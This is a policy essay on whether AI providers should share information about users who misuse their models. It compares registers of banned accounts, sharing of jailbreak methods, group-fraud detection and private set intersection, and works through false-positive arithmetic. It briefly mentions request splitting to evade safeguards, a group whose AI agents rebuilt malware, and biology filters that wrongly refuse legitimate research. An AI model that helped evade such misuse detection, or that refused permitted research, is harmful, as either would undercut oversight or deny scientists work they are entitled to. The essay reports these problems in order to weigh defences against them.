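A company can fail to recognize a banned user who returns, even among its own customers. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account used for conversations about gun violence. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026, *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*). OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who come back. But it discovered the killer's second account only after the killer's name became public, as O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government in a letter. Companies using a shared register would have the same matching problem with less information, since each would see only the few details that another had sent.

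A PDMP also starts from a legal list of drugs. Nobody has an equivalent list of requests to an AI model, because the same question can have a harmful or an innocent purpose. Brown and colleagues note that the perpetrator of an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In OODA Loop's *All it will take is one screw up*, Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out that the information behind a bioweapon also helps people make an antidote or a vaccine.

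Isak and Dressman recommend that providers look at what a user has obtained and ignore the user's intent. Providers then don't have to guess at motives, but a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can have the same record.

An American state can order every pharmacy within its borders to report, but no government has that power over every AI provider, so a register run by American companies would miss a person who moved to a Chinese one. A register could also lead providers to apply another company's rules where they make no sense. For example, Anthropic may ban someone for opening an account from a country where Claude is unavailable, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A provider that does business in that country should disregard the ban.

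### Open-weight models outside the register

People could avoid an AI register by using open-weight models, just as they could avoid PDMPs by using heroin, because neither substitute leaves a record. But heroin could fully replace prescription opioids for many users, while an open-weight model can replace a provider's model only for tasks it can do. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a register could deny someone the newest abilities for about that long. After that, it could only make the work slower or less convenient.

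Excluding people from every provider could also make them harder to watch. Someone who loses an account at one company may go to another, which may also notice them, but losing access everywhere at once gives them a stronger reason to switch to a private model, where nobody will notice them.

Honest users might also leave if bans became more common or harder to reverse. Digital Journal's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026) describes a similar shift to open-source models after government action against leading closed models. That action did not target individual users, so the shift is weak evidence of how people would respond to a register, but it suggests that many of them have an acceptable alternative.

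A register could still be useful, because relying on an open-weight model may hold someone back, as the weaker Claude models did the bird flu researcher. But any register should be narrow, since the benefit would be greatest for work that only the best models can do.

### Sharing methods

Under the most limited design, providers would share methods, such as the wording of a jailbreak or the way someone disguised a task, and nothing about users. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already do this. The Forum defends its narrow scope by arguing that vague mandates overwhelm companies with information that lacks context or relevance to their decisions.

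Under this design, users give up little privacy, and one provider's mistake about a user does not carry over to other providers. The design does little against request splitting by itself, but providers could also agree on lists of components like Magnet's. A provider might then investigate someone who had obtained only two of five components, if those two were rarely useful for anything else.

### Sharing details of organized groups

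Providers could also share what they know about organized groups. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic gives such groups code numbers, describes their methods, and names their malware and some of the websites they registered. It hopes other developers will recognize similar patterns on their own services.

Others have proposed more regular exchanges. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls for a center led by the US Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers would share early signs of coordinated campaigns and agencies would tell them which adversaries were probably responsible. It criticizes the government's own plan for a center for concentrating on industries that use AI and leaving out the companies that develop the most advanced models. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting AI systems that escape human control, recommends voluntary sharing with incentives,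 modeled on the groups in which financial companies exchange signs of fraud without exposing their confidential data.

Groups are easier to identify than individuals because weak evidence about many accounts adds up. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) tested this at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company, in a case where people had used large numbers of accounts to exploit promotions. One warning sign was right about only 16 percent of the users it flagged. When the researchers flagged users through merchants whose customers showed that sign unusually often, more than 91 percent of the flags were correct, and the method caught over 99 percent of the known fraudsters.

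The same reasoning could apply to AI accounts. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary users hide their location, and a provider finds 200 accounts that pay through the same small intermediary. It would expect about 10 of them to hide their location. If k of n accounts show a sign whose usual rate is p, a standard measure of how surprising this is would be

z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p))

If 150 of the 200 accounts hide their location, z is about 45. He and Loh reported results at thresholds of 10 and 40, so this group would stand out. It might still be innocent, because the accounts could belong to students in a country where foreign payment cards don't work and many people hide their location to avoid censorship.

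The method works only if the accounts have something in common. He and Loh argue that fraudsters can open thousands of accounts cheaply but have to collect the money through a few merchants or bank accounts, because each of those requires its own identity check. Resellers and distillation campaigns have similar bottlenecks, such as shared payment methods. A person who uses three accounts to get a few dangerous answers may have no such bottleneck, so sharing details of groups would do little to detect small projects.

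Such details can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. A list of that group's files would soon have been useless, but a description of its methods might have lasted longer.

### Sharing banned accounts

A register of banned accounts would contain identifiers, such as email addresses, phone numbers or payment details, of people banned for grave misuse after human review. A provider that found a match would examine what the person had done on its own service. This design resembles Lantern, but it would cover biological weapons or planned attacks instead of child exploitation.

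The restriction to grave misuse is essential because bans are very common. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It can ban an account for something as minor as a breach of the terms of service. A register that included every ban would fill up with people who pose no danger, making the few serious cases hard to find.

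People who deal with online abuse often ask for companies to share more information. Participants in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) wanted companies to exchange signals across platforms in real time. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers about customers who use AI to fake photographs of damaged goods, and they recommend fraud databases that platforms could share while protecting customers' privacy.

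The same interviews show that merchants often could not tell whether a complaint was true, especially about food that spoils. A shared database of suspicious customers could therefore include many honest people who had received moldy fruit. AI providers have a similar problem when they cannot tell why someone asked a question.

### Looking up every user before service

The widest design would copy a PDMP. Before serving a person, a provider would look up any flags that other providers had raised, including weak ones that had not led to a ban. Of the four designs, this one fits request splitting best, because it could combine suspicions about one person that are each too weak for a provider to act on. But it would require a common identifier for every user, and providers would have to store and share suspicions about people who had broken no rule.

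### Finding matches without revealing customers

Two providers could compare lists of users by exchanging hashes, or fingerprints, of email addresses, but this would not reliably hide the addresses. Although a hash cannot be directly reversed, the same address always produces the same hash, so anyone who receives the list can hash likely addresses and look for matches. They can draw guesses from common names, popular mail services and leaked customer lists. A computer making a billion guesses a second would get through ten billion addresses in ten seconds. If the providers added a secret word to each address before hashing it, outsiders could no longer guess this way, but members of the register who know the word still could.

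Private set intersection solves this problem by giving each provider its own secret. Suppose provider A has a list of banned users, and provider B wants to know whether any of its customers are on the list.

1. Both providers use the same public rule to turn each email address into a number.
2. B raises each customer's number to a secret power, b, and sends the results to A.
3. A raises each of these to its own secret power, a, and returns them in the same order.
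4. A also raises the numbers for its banned users to the power a and sends those to B.
5. B raises the banned users' numbers to the power b. Both lists now carry both secrets, and B looks for numbers that appear on each.

An address on both lists will match because the powers can be applied in either order: (xᵇ)ᵃ = (xᵃ)ᵇ. At each step, the providers keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work out the original number.

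Suppose the providers use a tiny prime, 23, an address becomes the number 3, A's secret is 4 and B's is 5. For B's customer, 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, and 13⁴ leaves 18. For A's banned user, 3⁴ leaves 12, and 12⁵ also leaves 18, so B has found a match. A different address that became the number 2 would end up as 6.

B learns which of its customers are on A's list and how long the list is, but not who else is on it. A learns only how many addresses B checked. A dishonest provider could still submit the address of someone who isn't a customer, such as a journalist, to find out whether A had banned them. The providers would therefore need limits on searches and a way to check that each one was submitting only its real customers' addresses.

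Cryptography can keep a flag private, but it cannot correct a wrong one. If A banned a scientist by mistake, B will receive the same mistake. The method also will not find a banned user who has opened an account with a new address.

### A billion users and 10,000 serious actors

Suppose a billion people use AI models and 10,000 of them are seriously trying to cause grave harm, though nobody knows the real number of such people. If the providers' software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it will correctly flag 9,000 people and wrongly flag 999,990, so fewer than 1 percent of the flags will be right.

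Human review could remove many of the mistakes, and large companies could afford it. At ten minutes per flag, it would take about 168,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 90 people. But the reviewers would read the private conversations of almost a million innocent users, and they would sometimes be unable to tell whether someone was curious or preparing to do harm.

The register could instead require two providers to flag the same person. If everyone uses both providers and the providers' errors are independent, both would flag 0.9 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 8,100 of the serious actors and only about 1,000 other people. About 89 percent of the people flagged by both would then be serious actors.

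In reality the errors are not independent. A virologist asks every provider about viruses, and a security tester hired to find weaknesses in companies' systems asks every provider how to break into them. The table shows how the result changes if the second provider repeats more of the first one's errors.

| Share of the first provider's wrong flags that the second repeats | People both flag wrongly | Share of double flags that are right |
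|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1,000 | 89% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 45% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 7% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 1.6% |

If the second provider repeats even one in ten of the first provider's mistakes, most double flags are wrong. Cooperation on methods could make this worse. The Frontier Model Forum says its sharing arrangements cover safety classifiers, the software that recognizes harmful requests. Two providers that use the same classifier will tend to flag the same innocent people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent flags would be.

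Waiting for two providers to flag someone also works badly against request splitting. If splitting a task reduced each provider's chance of flagging a serious actor from 90 to 30 percent, both would flag only 900 of the 10,000 serious actors. Even if the providers' errors were independent, fewer than half of the people flagged by both would be serious actors.

These numbers are a strong argument against refusing service because of a lookup. Most of the people refused would be innocent unless detection became far more accurate or the providers' mistakes overlapped very little. If a flag only prompted a provider to look more closely, it would do less harm, but the register would still hold about a million false suspicions.

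### What sharing bans could achieve

There is a stronger case for the narrower register of banned accounts, because it would make returning after a ban more expensive. At present, a banned person can open an account with another company using the same phone number and payment card. If the companies shared those details, the person would need new ones for every provider.

How much that costs depends on the identifier. A new email address is free, a new phone number or payment card costs a little, and a false identity that passes a document check costs more. He and Loh's argument about fraudsters applies here, because a register works best when it records something people cannot replace cheaply. Resellers may already have large supplies of phone numbers and cards, so the added cost would probably deter individuals more than professional networks.

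Sharing records of bans could also save time. If one company bans a person who has described a plan to attack a school, another could examine that person's account the same day without waiting for its own software to flag it. Tumbler Ridge, often the kind of case people have in mind, is weak evidence for a register between companies because the second account O'Leary describes was also at OpenAI, where better matching might have found it.

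### What could go wrong

The most direct danger of a shared register is that a person could lose every service at once. Someone who loses one AI account can usually switch to another, but a programmer who loses all of them may be unable to work. Bans can already spread within a company. In February 2026, Google restricted users who had reached its AI models through an outside tool called OpenClaw, and some also lost access to their wider Google accounts, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026). A register could spread bans across the industry if companies treated each other's bans as proof of misuse.

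Scientists would be especially at risk from mistaken flags. In a brief on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that filters may produce many false positives and block legitimate research questions. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for measuring whether models refuse the right biology requests, warns that refusing harmless requests hurts researchers. A refusal delays a scientist briefly, but a flag shared with other companies could affect their work for years. Some scientists might stop asking legitimate questions about dangerous viruses, including questions about treatment.

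Governments would also want access. AI companies already report some users to the police without being asked. In September 2026, Anthropic alerted the authorities after a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun, and police arrested her for making written threats, according to Cheon and colleagues. A register would also let investigators check many companies' suspicions in one place. American courts have let federal agents obtain prescription records from this kind of shared register, and a list of people suspected of seeking weapons would tempt investigators more.

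The same list would be valuable to a thief. After the Virginia breach, patients had reason to fear that strangers knew which medicines they took. People in an AI register could face blackmail over a false accusation. Private set intersection would not protect them if an intruder reached the original list at the company that made it.

Finally, a company could use the register against competitors. A provider that suspected a rival's engineers of distillation could report their accounts as a security threat, and other providers might then cut off the rival's staff. Even accurate matches can reveal which customers two companies share. Limiting the register to threats to life would remove much of this temptation, but it would also exclude distillation, which providers have been keenest to cooperate on.

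### Review, expiry, notice, appeal and audit

A person with relevant expertise should review a case before a company shares it, because a biologist is more likely than a general moderator to recognize ordinary vaccine research. The company that receives the signal should then look for a violation on its own service. Lantern requires both reviews, although BSR warned that understaffed companies might skip the second.

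Entries also need to expire. Phone companies reassign numbers, people give up email addresses, and a student who asked alarming questions at 19 may be a physician at 30. Deleting entries after a year or two would remove many outdated ones, and a company could renew an entry if it had new evidence.

Notice is harder because telling people they are on the register may help them evade it. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six American AI companies to see how they decide when to report users to the police. None disclosed the specific facts that lead to a report or whether the company tells the user afterward. Cheon and colleagues argue that passing a conversation to a new recipient, or using it for a new purpose, needs its own justification. By that reasoning, a user's consent to misuse checks by one company does not settle whether that company may tell five others. A delayed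 notice, perhaps after six months, would protect most investigations and still let an innocent person object.

An appeal is useful only if the correction reaches every company that received the signal. Appeals are also a poor measure of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic reports that in the second half of 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. That is about 3 percent of the bans that people appealed, or 0.1 percent of all bans. The true error rate could be much higher, because many people never appeal, or lower among serious cases, where reviewers may take more care.

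An outside auditor could check a random sample of 400 flags and estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points. If that estimate were published each year, readers would learn more from it than they do from Lantern's counts of signals and actions.

The auditor would need to be independent of the companies. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to model the authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority could host a register or set rules for one, but it would be checking the companies that founded it. *Signals in the Noise* recommends long-term funding from outside the industry for independent monitoring, because many of the organizations best placed to do it depend on the companies they monitor.

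Someone also has to decide what counts as grave misuse, and the answer can change quickly. OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge account to police in 2025 because its reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account under its newer criteria. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, British Columbia premier David Eby called it unacceptable for companies to make such decisions alone. Lower thresholds may be right after a tragedy, but they would also put more people in the register. Publishing the criteria and requiring outside approval to widen them would at least make the change visible.

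### Checking identities only for dangerous capabilities

Providers could avoid much of this by checking only people who want access to the most dangerous capabilities. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes this for biology. It borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify customers' identities before serving them and then monitor what they do. The reasoning is that software cannot reliably tell from a biological request whether the result will be harmful, so providers should pay more attention to who is asking.

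This would help with the virologist whom every provider flags. If a university has confirmed that she studies coronaviruses, the provider can expect questions about them and focus on requests that do not fit her work. It would also leave most users anonymous. A small group of verified people is easier to monitor than a billion unverified ones, and its members would know they are being monitored.

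Verification also has weaknesses. *BioTIER* points out that scientists may share their login details, that impostors may fake an affiliation, and that institutions differ in how well they supervise research. Confirming a person's identity also doesn't reveal their intentions. *BioTIER* therefore suggests limiting even verified researchers' access to information about the most dangerous organisms. The Forum's brief adds that identity checks may exclude people with good reasons to remain anonymous. Independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries could also find it hard to qualify, because they may lack a well-known institution to vouch for them.

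Providers would still need to agree on which capabilities require verification. If one company asks for proof of identity and another gives the same help to anyone, people who want to hide their identity will choose the second. Companies can agree on this standard without sharing any users' names.

Other checks can work even when the AI model is private. Someone who designs a virus on a home computer may still have to order DNA from a manufacturer. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* identifies oversight of these orders and safeguards on the models as the two critical points for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks. Manufacturers can compare an order with known dangerous sequences and verify the customer. When the Forum wrote its brief, the law did not require this screening and some manufacturers did not do it, so a customer could split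 an order among several suppliers or look for one that didn't check.

Cloud companies, which rent out the computers needed to run large models, are another possible checkpoint. In 2023, GovAI's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that the US government require these companies to verify their customers, mainly to oversee the development of the most advanced models. A similar rule could reach some people who run powerful open-weight models on rented machines, but not those whose models are small enough to run on their own computers.
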